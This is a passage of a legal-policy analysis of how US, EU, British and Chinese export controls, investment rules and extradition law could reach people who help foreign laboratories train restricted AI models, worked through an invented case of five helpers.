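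Companies reacted within days. According to press reports at the time, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese memory maker, and Naura, a Chinese equipment company, told its American employees to stop development work. It is much less clear how many engineers resigned, moved or changed citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, seems to have changed his citizenship. He was an American citizen in 2022, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 lists him as Chinese.

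BIS narrowed the rule a year later. Individuals are now exempt if they work for a company that is based in the United States or one of a group of mostly allied countries and is not majority-owned by a Chinese company. ASML's American engineers therefore no longer need a personal licence under this rule, although Dutch export controls may still stop ASML itself. A freelancer is exempt only for work done for an eligible company.

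The rule also exempts administrative and clerical work, such as preparing financial documents or arranging a shipment that someone else has approved. A law on restricted AI development could protect junior staff in the same way, changing "authorise, deliver or service" to something like "authorise, supply or operate".

A similar rule would probably work more slowly against AI training, because the skills for training models are widespread. A chip factory, by contrast, stops working properly if nobody services its machines, and only a few companies know how to service them.

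### Training models for Chinese companies

On 13 May 2025 the agency explained how its rules apply to AI training in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). The statement concerns training for companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A licence may be necessary in three situations:

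- Someone exports advanced chips to a cloud provider or another party, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for such a company.
- A cloud provider or anyone else who already has the chips puts them to that use, or hands them to someone who will.
- A US person provides any support or service, knowing that it may assist the training.

In each case the statement applies only if the helper also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud firm that trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer therefore doesn't need a licence under it, however large the model is.

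Even so, a firm that has read the statement's official warning about military uses of Chinese models will struggle to plead ignorance of that possibility. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the statement is not a regulation but raises expectations about what companies should know and check.

The statement also warns that BIS may put foreign companies on the Entity List, even if they have broken no rule, for training models for Chinese companies when those models "could support" weapons or military intelligence. Exports to parties on the list need a licence, which is usually refused, so a foreign cloud firm could lose its supply of American chips. A committee of several government departments decides whom to list by majority vote, without a prior hearing.

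Supporters of a ban might like this flexibility because the government can act before a training run finishes and without proving what anyone knew. But it also makes the rule very hard for suppliers to predict, because almost any capable general-purpose model could support military intelligence in some way.

### Handling goods after someone else's violation

General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations forbids anyone from selling, financing, buying, storing, using, transporting or servicing an item covered by the regulations if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. It is the closest rule in export law to accomplice liability, but it doesn't require the helper to want the violation to succeed.

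US export controls can also apply to non-Americans. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that certain Chinese AI chips, including three from Huawei, probably fall under these controls because they were very likely made with American technology. Crowell & Moring notes that, if BIS is right about how the chips were made, the controls apply to non-US persons anywhere. Because BIS published its warning, a company that uses these chips can no longer easily claim it didn't know how they were probably made.

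In the invented case, suppose the reseller shipped its 1,500 chips without the required licence. An engineer who learned this and kept the chips running could violate General Prohibition 10, and so could a data centre that housed them. But if every chip was supplied legally, the prohibition does not apply, even if the training is extremely dangerous.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best American chips could rent access to them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips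 and used some of them to serve Chinese customers.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit how much computing large cloud firms could place outside the United States and its closest allies. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into tiers and introduced the first export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Weights matter for cloud services because a customer who rents chips to train a model keeps the weights afterward. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the rule also added warning signs for suppliers to watch for and extended US jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad.

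The control on weights applied only to unpublished models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. This was the closest American export law had come to restricting help based on how powerful the AI was. But it had no practical effect, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

#### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and replaced part of it with a narrower control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because of an executive order, the new rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever older rules used "artificial intelligence". The term is unrelated to the superintelligence that the proposed bans would cover, and existing commercial models fall well within its scope.

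Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another D:5 country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200, the chip in the invented case, has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations at 16 bits, so it scores 36,000. The limit is therefore

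$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{2{,}250 \times 16} \approx 333 \text{ chips}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips for Nvidia's older H100.

This limit applies to capacity at one moment, unlike the compute thresholds in the proposed bans, which apply to the total operations in a training run. At 30% utilisation, 333 B200 chips would need about 51 days to perform $10^{24}$ operations and 514 days to perform $10^{25}$. One advantage of limiting capacity is that a data centre operator always knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer. Another is that the limit applies whether the customer is training a model or only running one.

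Customers also have an obvious way round the limit, which is to split work between data centres. Six data centres, each just below the limit, could together perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 86 days. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system, but it would be hard to apply to a customer that links unrelated data centres with its own software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the limit and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for public comment.

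The duty continues after the chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, the operator needs a licence for chips it already has. Operators that were already serving such a company have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if someone files a report with BIS.

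Suppliers to a foreign data centre must also find out how it checks its customers, and whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers a data centre whose customer is based outside China but trains models for a Chinese company. This is much stricter than the British draft bill, under which a supplier that asks no questions may have nothing to report.

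#### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The rule may be vulnerable in court. Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and renting out a chip that stays in the same building may not count as any of these. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS can answer that it is attaching a condition to the chips it allows abroad, which is a familiar kind of export control. A company may have to wait for a penalty case to test this in court, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review.

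BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it began to require a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" based in China. It now says this always covered chips for a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rentals and companies had built a business assuming that rentals were legal. The criticism is persuasive, because even if the 2023 wording can be read this way, BIS gave companies little warning that it would be.

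Nvidia has adopted the same 50% threshold. It will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the argument about BIS's powers by adding remote access to the activities BIS can license. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill the month before, but the Senate had not passed it by late November. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024.

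The act would let BIS decide later which chips, countries and uses to restrict, and wouldn't itself ban any particular service. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) notes that negligence about whether someone is using an item remotely would be enough for liability, a lower fault standard than in the current regulations. The act could also reach computing inside the United States. The November rule concerns chips that leave the country, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more services.

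A smaller proposal from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud firms report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting is much easier for the industry to accept than the compulsory reporting in ControlAI's draft, but firms with the most to hide would be the least likely to report.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has better prospects, because congressional leaders agreed in early December to put it in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would also include two related measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. The bill had not passed at that point, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

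The version of the OVERWATCH Act that went to the House would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would often need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale that the president wanted.

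Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would go furthest. It would ban AI imports from China and exports to it, forbid US persons to do AI research there or with certain Chinese organisations, and ban American investment in Chinese AI. It would cover almost every kind of helper, regardless of the model's size or any connection to weapons. Critics pointed out that the import ban could make it a crime to download a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill, and like the Sanders and Casar bill, it will lapse in January 2027.

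### American money in Chinese AI

The US outbound investment rule, in Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers investments by US persons in companies connected to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. Its treatment of AI is unusual because it uses compute thresholds:

| What the company develops | Effect on an American investor |
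|---|---|
| A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Prohibited |
| A system of any size exclusively or intentionally for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Another model trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations | Allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury |

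Investors must also notify the Treasury about deals involving smaller systems for certain purposes, such as cybersecurity and controlling robots, usually within 30 days after the deal closes. The thresholds are low enough to cover some fairly modest models. An American who invested in a Chinese company that used as much computing as *Thomson* did would have to report the investment.

The rule covers shares, joint ventures and some debt that can be converted into shares. It generally leaves out ordinary bank loans, payment processing and publicly traded securities. It also bars an American manager at a foreign investment fund from telling the fund to make a prohibited deal, but the manager can usually comply by staying out of the decision.

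The knowledge test is stricter than the one for work under section 744.6 because it also covers "reason to know". An investor can therefore be liable for missing something that a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed. This test suits investors better than chip sellers because an investor can ask for a company's training plans, get a promise in the contract, and refuse to invest if the answers are unsatisfactory.

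Congress wrote this programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act of December 2025. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as additional countries, along with Venezuela while the Maduro regime lasted. The act also adds technologies. It extends to entities under the direction or control of a covered foreign company, and drops a test based on income from subsidiaries and other investments, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025).

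None of this takes effect until the Treasury writes new regulations, which are due by 13 March 2027, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that investors must follow the existing rule in the meantime. The act gives the Treasury considerable freedom over the details, so the compute thresholds could change.

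### The five helpers under American law

Suppose the treaty state in the invented case is the United States and the laboratory has its headquarters in China. The laboratory is training a commercial model with no known military purpose, on chips that the EAR cover.

| Helper | Position under current US rules |
|---|---|
| Cloud firm | Needs a licence, because its 2,500 chips score 90 million TPP, more than seven times the limit |
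| Chip reseller | Needs a licence to supply 1,500 advanced chips to a company based in China |
| Investor | Can invest, because a foreigner doesn't become a US person by using an American bank |
| Engineer | Can generally work there, unless the engineer knows of a link to weapons or military intelligence, or of a violation involving the chips |
| Academic | Can publish the method |

A general offence of assistance was hardest to apply to the cloud firm, because the firm couldn't tell how many operations the laboratory would perform. Under this rule, it only needs to know how many chips it is renting out and who owns the customer. A ban on restricted AI development could similarly limit the capacity that suppliers provide, while keeping the limit on total operations for developers.

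An American would break the law by buying a stake in this laboratory, because its training run exceeds $10^{25}$ operations, but might be allowed to run the training. This is inconsistent, because the engineer probably contributes far more to the project than a minority shareholder does. Hawley's bill would remove the inconsistency by banning both, but only for China.

If the laboratory moved its headquarters to Switzerland and had no Chinese parent, customer or military connection, the helpers would generally need no licence. Critics of a ban may see this as a strength, since the controls don't affect most of the world's AI companies, but supporters see it as the main defect, because a dangerous system would be just as dangerous in Switzerland.

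### Technical assistance from the European Union

Article 8 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, controls technical assistance related to listed goods, software and technology. Assistance includes repairs, development, testing, training and advice, and can be given by telephone or online. The controls again cover a narrow set of purposes, mainly weapons of mass destruction and, for countries under an arms embargo, military uses.

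A European provider needs authorisation if the authorities have told it that the items may be for one of these purposes. If the provider finds out itself, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. This is easier for a small consultancy than the American system, where helpers must work out when they need a licence, but it works only if the authorities answer quickly. Member states can also extend the control to unlisted items, or to providers that merely have grounds for suspicion, so the duty can differ between countries.

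Europe also ties the duty to residence rather than citizenship. A French engineer who lives in Paris and advises a foreign weapons programme online is covered, but one who has moved abroad permanently usually isn't. Section 744.6, by contrast, binds Americans wherever they live.

It is unclear whether the military part of Article 8 applies to China, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989, after the Tiananmen Square massacre. The regulation counts only embargoes based on a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. A European AI consultant should ask the national authorities before working for the Chinese army, but the answer may depend on which country the consultant lives in.

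## How far beyond its borders can a state enforce such a duty?

A state can make it a crime for its citizens to help a foreign laboratory, but it usually can't send its police abroad to arrest them. International law treats making laws and enforcing them as separate powers. States have fairly wide freedom to make laws about conduct in other countries, which lawyers call extraterritorial jurisdiction, but they almost always need the other state's consent to enforce those laws there.

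The classic example is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey arrested a French officer when the steamer reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held, on its president's casting vote, that Turkey could try him. It also said that no state may use its power in another state's territory unless international law permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey.

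American courts are unusually willing to try defendants regardless of how they were brought to the country. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed the trial of Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, even though men working for US agents had kidnapped him in Guadalajara. Mexico was furious, and the trial judge later acquitted Alvarez-Machain for lack of evidence. A state that kidnapped engineers to enforce an AI ban would risk losing the foreign cooperation the ban needs.

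### When can a state make law for conduct abroad?

States mostly rely on five grounds, and some are much more secure than others.

| Ground | Link with the state | How firmly established | Possible use against a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | At least part of the conduct takes place there | Undisputed | A foreign firm that rents out chips located there |
| Nationality | The helper is a citizen or a company incorporated there | Firm, although some states use it only for serious crimes | A citizen working for a laboratory abroad |
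| Effects | Conduct abroad causes substantial harm there | Common in competition law, disputed elsewhere | A foreign reseller, if its sale led to harm |
| Protection of the state | Conduct abroad threatens the state's security or basic functions | Accepted for a short list of crimes, such as spying and counterfeiting money | A foreigner who helps to build a system that could overpower the state |
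| Universality | None, because the crime is serious enough for any state to punish | Narrow, mainly piracy, genocide, war crimes and torture | Nobody at present |

Doyle (2010), in *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law*, notes that crime is usually governed by the law of the place where it occurs, but that a surprising number of American criminal laws apply abroad. Most concern ships and aircraft, crimes condemned by treaty, attacks on government staff or property, and crimes with an impact in the United States.

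Supporters of a ban could argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so every state could rely on the effects and protection grounds. The British draft's definition suits this argument well, because it depends on whether a system can seriously damage national security. A compute threshold suits the argument less well, since most training runs above $10^{24}$ or $10^{25}$ operations have so far harmed no foreign state.

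It is difficult to base jurisdiction on the harm from restricted AI development because that harm is a prediction. When companies abroad fix prices, by contrast, a court can measure what their customers overpaid. If a possible future catastrophe were enough to establish jurisdiction, China and the United States could each claim authority over every engineer in the other's laboratories. Territory and nationality are much safer grounds for a duty not to assist, although a company can often avoid the nationality ground by using a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere.

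### What would Congress have to write?

US courts assume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for interpreting statutes and doesn't limit Congress's power to regulate conduct abroad.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors lost money on the bank's shares when it wrote down the value of a mortgage business in Florida. They claimed that fraud in Florida had inflated the business's value. An appeals court weighed the case's links to each country and dismissed it because the heart of the alleged scheme was in Australia, according to ASIL's *Morrison v. Nat’l Australia Bank Ltd*. The Supreme Court also ruled for the bank but rejected the balancing test. It reasoned that the US securities statute did not clearly apply abroad and that the statute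 focused on the purchase and sale of securities, which in this case had taken place in Australia.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the US Supreme Court turned this reasoning into a two-step test. A court first looks for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

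Suppose Congress banned "assisting restricted AI development" without saying where the ban applied. An engineer in California who helped run a training cluster in Switzerland could argue that the law focused on the training, which happened in Switzerland, while the prosecutor would answer that it focused on the assistance, which happened in California. Congress could settle the argument by stating that the offence is the act of assisting, wherever the training happens.

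The *RJR* case concerned an alleged scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The European Community and 26 member states sued under the American racketeering law, which punishes patterns of other crimes. That law doesn't state that it applies abroad, but the laws defining some of those crimes do, including the ban on material support for terrorism. The Court held that the racketeering law could apply abroad to the same extent as those laws. It wrote that an express statement is "not essential", but described the racketeering law as a rare statute that clearly applies abroad without one.

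The Europeans still lost, because the Court applied the presumption again to the part of the law that lets private victims sue. It held that the phrase "any person injured" was not clear enough to cover injuries abroad. Sanders and Casar's summary uses similar language, saying their bill would forbid "any person or entity" to develop superintelligence. If the bill's full text is no clearer, a court might apply the ban only inside the United States.

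The presumption has also become harder to overcome. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* argues that it increasingly resembles a requirement for explicit wording. In 2023 the Supreme Court threw out an award of about $96 million for trademark infringement because the lower court had applied the law to all the defendants' infringing conduct abroad, according to Justia's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023).

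Criminal law is less consistent. *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes* (2018) reports that federal courts rarely apply the presumption against extraterritoriality to crimes and instead rely on *United States v. Bowman* (1922), a case about defrauding a company that the US government owned. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Extraterritorial Reach of Criminal Statutes* explains that the Court inferred that Congress meant to punish this fraud anywhere, because a government has a right to defend itself. A prosecutor could argue that superintelligence threatens the government too, but a contract between an engineer and a Swiss laboratory is very different from defrauding the US government. *The Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* also notes that *Bowman* left open whether the law covered the one British defendant.

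Copying section 2339B, the law against supporting terrorist organisations, would be much safer. It expressly applies abroad and lists the required links to the United States, such as American nationality, conduct partly in the country, or the offender's later presence there. An AI statute could do the same and add that it applies even if the training was legal where it took place.

The drafter should state the law's reach abroad in the offence itself. After *Morrison*, Congress tried to let the government bring securities cases over significant steps taken in the United States, or foreign conduct with a "foreseeable substantial effect" there. But it wrote the provision as a rule about which cases courts can hear, which *Morrison* had just held is a separate question from where a law applies. An appeals court later accepted that Congress's intention was clear, but the wording had given defendants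 an argument that better drafting would have prevented.

### Who escapes under the British draft?

ControlAI's British draft takes almost the opposite approach. Under clause 38, someone commits an offence only if "the activities to which the offence relates" are carried out in the United Kingdom.

The clause is fairly broad for projects carried out partly in Britain. It covers an activity if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A foreign laboratory that rented 2,500 of its 4,000 chips in a British data centre would probably meet that test. It also covers people abroad who direct, control, materially influence or cause activities in Britain. An American executive who approved a British laboratory's budget from California could therefore commit the offence.

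If the laboratory is wholly foreign, the result depends on whether "activities" means the training or the help given to it. If it means the training, even an engineer working in London could legally help. Under the second meaning, the engineer is acting in Britain and could be guilty. The second meaning fits the main offence better, because clause 7 punishes people for their own activities, including facilitation. A British investor who stays in London would then be at some risk, although clause 38 mentions funding only as a way of influencing someone else's activities. Parliament would need to clarify the term, because the draft does very little about foreign laboratories if "activities" means the training.

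Clause 22 wouldn't close the gap, because it covers people who contribute to someone else's offence, and a laboratory that works wholly abroad doesn't commit one. For the same reason, a British supplier that learned about the foreign training run might have nothing to report.

Suppose Britain is the treaty state in the invented case. Even on the broader reading, the cloud firm, the reseller, the investor and the engineer would probably all escape, because they act in the third country. The investor's payment goes through a British bank and the reseller bought its chips from a British distributor, but these are unlikely to be a substantial part of what either of them did. The academic is the only one of the five who acts in Britain, and also the only one who knows nothing about the laboratory.

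There are sensible reasons to keep the clause narrow. Doing so avoids disputes with other governments and spares British companies from having to monitor foreign subsidiaries. ControlAI's draft still addresses the danger from abroad by requiring the government to plan for a superintelligence built there.

Britain already bans some assistance with weapons beyond its borders. Section 50 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to help a foreigner do something abroad that would break British law on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons if a British person did it. It applies to British citizens and companies wherever they are, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A similar section for AI would cover a British engineer who helped a foreign developer train a restricted model abroad, even if the training was legal there.

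Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests basing jurisdiction on effects instead. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, while relying on foreign regulators where possible. This test suits developers better than helpers, since it would be hard to connect one shipment of chips with harm in Britain.

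### Can a law follow the goods?

The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreigners make abroad and sell to other foreigners. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which goes back to 1959. Suppose a European company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and the reseller in the invented case wants to sell it. The reseller can work out whether American law applies in four steps:

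1. Check whether the chip is powerful enough to be on the list of controlled items. One like Nvidia's B200 is.
2. Check how it was made. The rule covers a chip if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as design software. It also covers a chip from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology or software, and this includes testing equipment.
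3. Check where it is going. The rule covers destinations such as China, as well as companies elsewhere that have their headquarters in China.
4. If the answer is yes at every step, get an American licence before selling, whatever the seller's nationality.

The second step makes the rule powerful, because advanced chips are very hard to make without American tools or software. Until 2020 TSMC could use American machines to make chips that Huawei had designed. BIS then extended the rule to products for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company that September. In October 2022 BIS added a version for advanced computing chips in general.

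The hard drive maker Seagate kept selling to Huawei after its two main competitors had stopped. BIS said the equipment Seagate used to make the drives brought them under the rule, and the company agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million.

None of the five grounds for jurisdiction clearly supports a rule that binds foreign companies abroad because they use a state's technology. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and several governments told their companies to deliver anyway. Reagan withdrew the measures after about five months.

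The chip rules have caused less open resistance, partly because the United States has negotiated with the governments that matter most. When BIS wrote a new version for chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted exports from countries with their own controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. A coalition that banned restricted AI development could avoid much of the legal argument if every major chipmaking state agreed to the rule in advance.

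Such a coalition would have to change the third step to cover chips for unlicensed training above the threshold in any country. The reseller would then need a licence even to sell to a Swiss laboratory. But the rule would not affect the academic's published method, and it would weaken as China learned to make chips without American technology.

### China's ban on helping foreign rare-earth producers

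China has used nationality to impose something close to a general duty not to assist. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 62, which controls technology for producing rare earths, a group of metals essential for strong magnets. It also forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to give "substantive" help to rare-earth mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling abroad without permission.

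Unlike most American controls on US persons, this ban required no link to weapons or military intelligence. A Chinese engineer would have needed permission to advise a magnet factory in Texas, even if its magnets were only for washing machines. The same wording, with AI training in place of rare earths, would cover the remote engineer in the invented case.

A companion measure, Announcement No. 61, resembled the foreign direct product rule. It would have required Chinese permission to trade certain foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China would have reviewed permit applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

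China suspended both measures on 7 November 2025, after a trade agreement with the United States. The suspension was due to last until 10 November 2026, so the ban on assistance has applied again since then unless Beijing extended the suspension.

This history shows the risk of using such duties in trade negotiations. Engineers can't sensibly plan their careers around a rule that may disappear after a month and come back a year later. This history also shows that countries other than the United States can restrict whom their citizens help. An American researcher could one day have Chinese colleagues who need Beijing's permission to stay in the job.

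### Extradition and evidence

If a helper is abroad, the prosecuting state usually needs to request extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality: the conduct must be a crime in both states, though the two offences don't need the same name.

Extradition can be harder when the conduct took place outside the state that wants the suspect. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), the obstacles can include dual criminality requirements, a reluctance to recognise extraterritorial jurisdiction, and exemptions for a country's own nationals or for political offences. Newer American treaties deal with some of these problems, but many countries, including China, still refuse to extradite their own citizens.

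Clause 38 would make it harder for Britain to extradite people to its allies. Under the Extradition Act 2003, Britain can generally extradite someone to a country such as the United States for conduct outside that country's territory only if British law punishes equivalent conduct abroad. If the British ban applied only within Britain, a court would probably have to refuse an American request to extradite an engineer who had helped a foreign laboratory from a third country.

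The prosecution also needs evidence, such as server logs, contracts and bank records. States ask for these through mutual legal assistance, in which one government uses its own legal powers to collect evidence for another. This process can be slow. A 2013 review for President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Some treaties also require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both states, before the authorities will search a building.

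Since 2018 American authorities have been able to order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it stores abroad. This would help if the laboratory used an American email service, but less so if it ran everything on its own machines. Witnesses abroad pose a harder problem, because the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront witnesses against them, which limits the use of testimony recorded abroad (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

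A treaty can make enforcement across borders easier by requiring members either to extradite suspects or to put the case before their own prosecutors. The 1970 convention against aircraft hijacking and the convention against torture both have this rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give one another legal assistance but has no such rule.

Even a clear duty can take years to enforce. Belgium asked Senegal in 2005 to extradite Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, over torture and other crimes. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

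### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

A well-known modern example of dual criminality is the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. Canadian police arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's links with Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, exposing the bank to the risk of breaking US sanctions.

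Canada no longer had similar sanctions against Iran, so Meng's lawyers argued that she had done nothing that would be a crime there. Judge Heather Holmes rejected this argument in May 2020. She held that the essence of the alleged conduct was fraud, which is a crime in Canada, and that the American sanctions were relevant because they explained why the alleged lies put the bank at risk.

A prosecutor in an AI case could use the same approach. If a helper lied to a bank or cloud firm about a training run, the charge could be fraud, even in a country with no ban on restricted AI development. But this works only if the lie put someone at risk of a loss, so a helper who is completely open about the project couldn't be charged this way.

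The case also shows that arresting someone for extradition can put the arresting country's own citizens at risk. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, nine days after Meng's arrest and held them for more than a thousand days. In September 2021, before the judge had decided whether to commit her for extradition, Meng reached an agreement with the prosecutors, accepted a statement of facts and flew home. The United States dropped the charges in 2022. A small country might reasonably hesitate to arrest a senior engineer from a Chinese or American laboratory.

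### Three outcomes for the remote engineer

The engineer in the invented case is a citizen of the treaty state who lives in the third country and keeps a foreign laboratory's training run going. Suppose the treaty state makes it a crime for its citizens to give such help anywhere, but the work is legal in both the third country and the laboratory's state.

#### The engineer stays in the third country

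A state that has joined the treaty can issue a warrant for an engineer who does restricted work in a country where that work is legal, but its police can't make the arrest there. An extradition request would fail for lack of dual criminality, because the work is a crime in only one of the two countries, unless the engineer had also done something that is a crime in both, such as lying to a supplier. Interpol can circulate a request for arrest, but each country decides whether to act on it.

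The treaty state could still freeze the engineer's property at home or, if its law allows, cancel the engineer's passport. These measures would deter people who have family at home or want to return. They would have much less effect on someone who has settled permanently in the third country and can become a citizen there. New citizenship wouldn't usually erase the old offence, but it could give the engineer a second passport and protection from extradition.

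#### The engineer goes home

If an engineer suspected of assisting a restricted training run abroad enters the country, the police can arrest them at the airport without extradition. It is harder to prove that the run exceeded $10^{25}$ operations and that the engineer knowingly helped with it. The best records are in countries that consider the work legal and may refuse to provide them.

However, the engineer may be carrying a laptop with messages about the run, and a provider in the treaty state may hold the engineer's email. If these show how many chips were used, for how long and at what utilisation, an expert can estimate the total computation. A conviction is realistic, especially if investigators also find the investor's copy of the plan, which gives the size of the run.

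#### The engineer changes planes in another treaty state

The engineer is in the same position as Meng. Police can arrest the engineer at the home state's request, but a judge must then decide whether equivalent conduct would be a crime under local law. If the arresting state also punishes its own citizens for helping laboratories abroad, the judge can probably approve the extradition. If it has copied clause 38, the engineer may be free to leave.

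A duty to extradite or prosecute would help only if the treaty also required every member to make the conduct a crime and give its courts the necessary jurisdiction. The transit state would then have to send the engineer home or put the case before its own prosecutors. The engineer could still contest extradition for years, as Meng did, but an engineer without Huawei's money might well agree to go home and negotiate a plea.

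## Can secondary sanctions reach foreign helpers?

A state that can't arrest a foreign helper can still use secondary sanctions to force the helper to choose between two markets. If a Turkish bank in Istanbul handles payments in lira for an Iranian bank, it usually breaks no American law. But the US Treasury can respond by cutting off the Turkish bank's access to dollars, which is worth far more to most banks than Iranian business. In the invented case, the treaty state could tell the cloud firm in the third country to drop the laboratory or lose its supply of new chips and its customers in the treaty state.

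A foreign firm has no legal duty to choose the treaty state, so there is no crime to prosecute and nobody to extradite. But the sanctions deter only helpers that would lose something if sanctioned.

### How a bank loses access to dollars

Foreign banks make most dollar payments through correspondent accounts, which are accounts they hold at American banks. The Treasury can close them in six steps:

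1. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts the target, such as an Iranian bank, on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. Americans must freeze the target's property and stop dealing with it. This is still a primary sanction.
2. A statute or executive order lets the Treasury penalise foreign banks for significant transactions with the target. There is no fixed minimum, so officials consider the size and number of payments and what the bank's managers knew.
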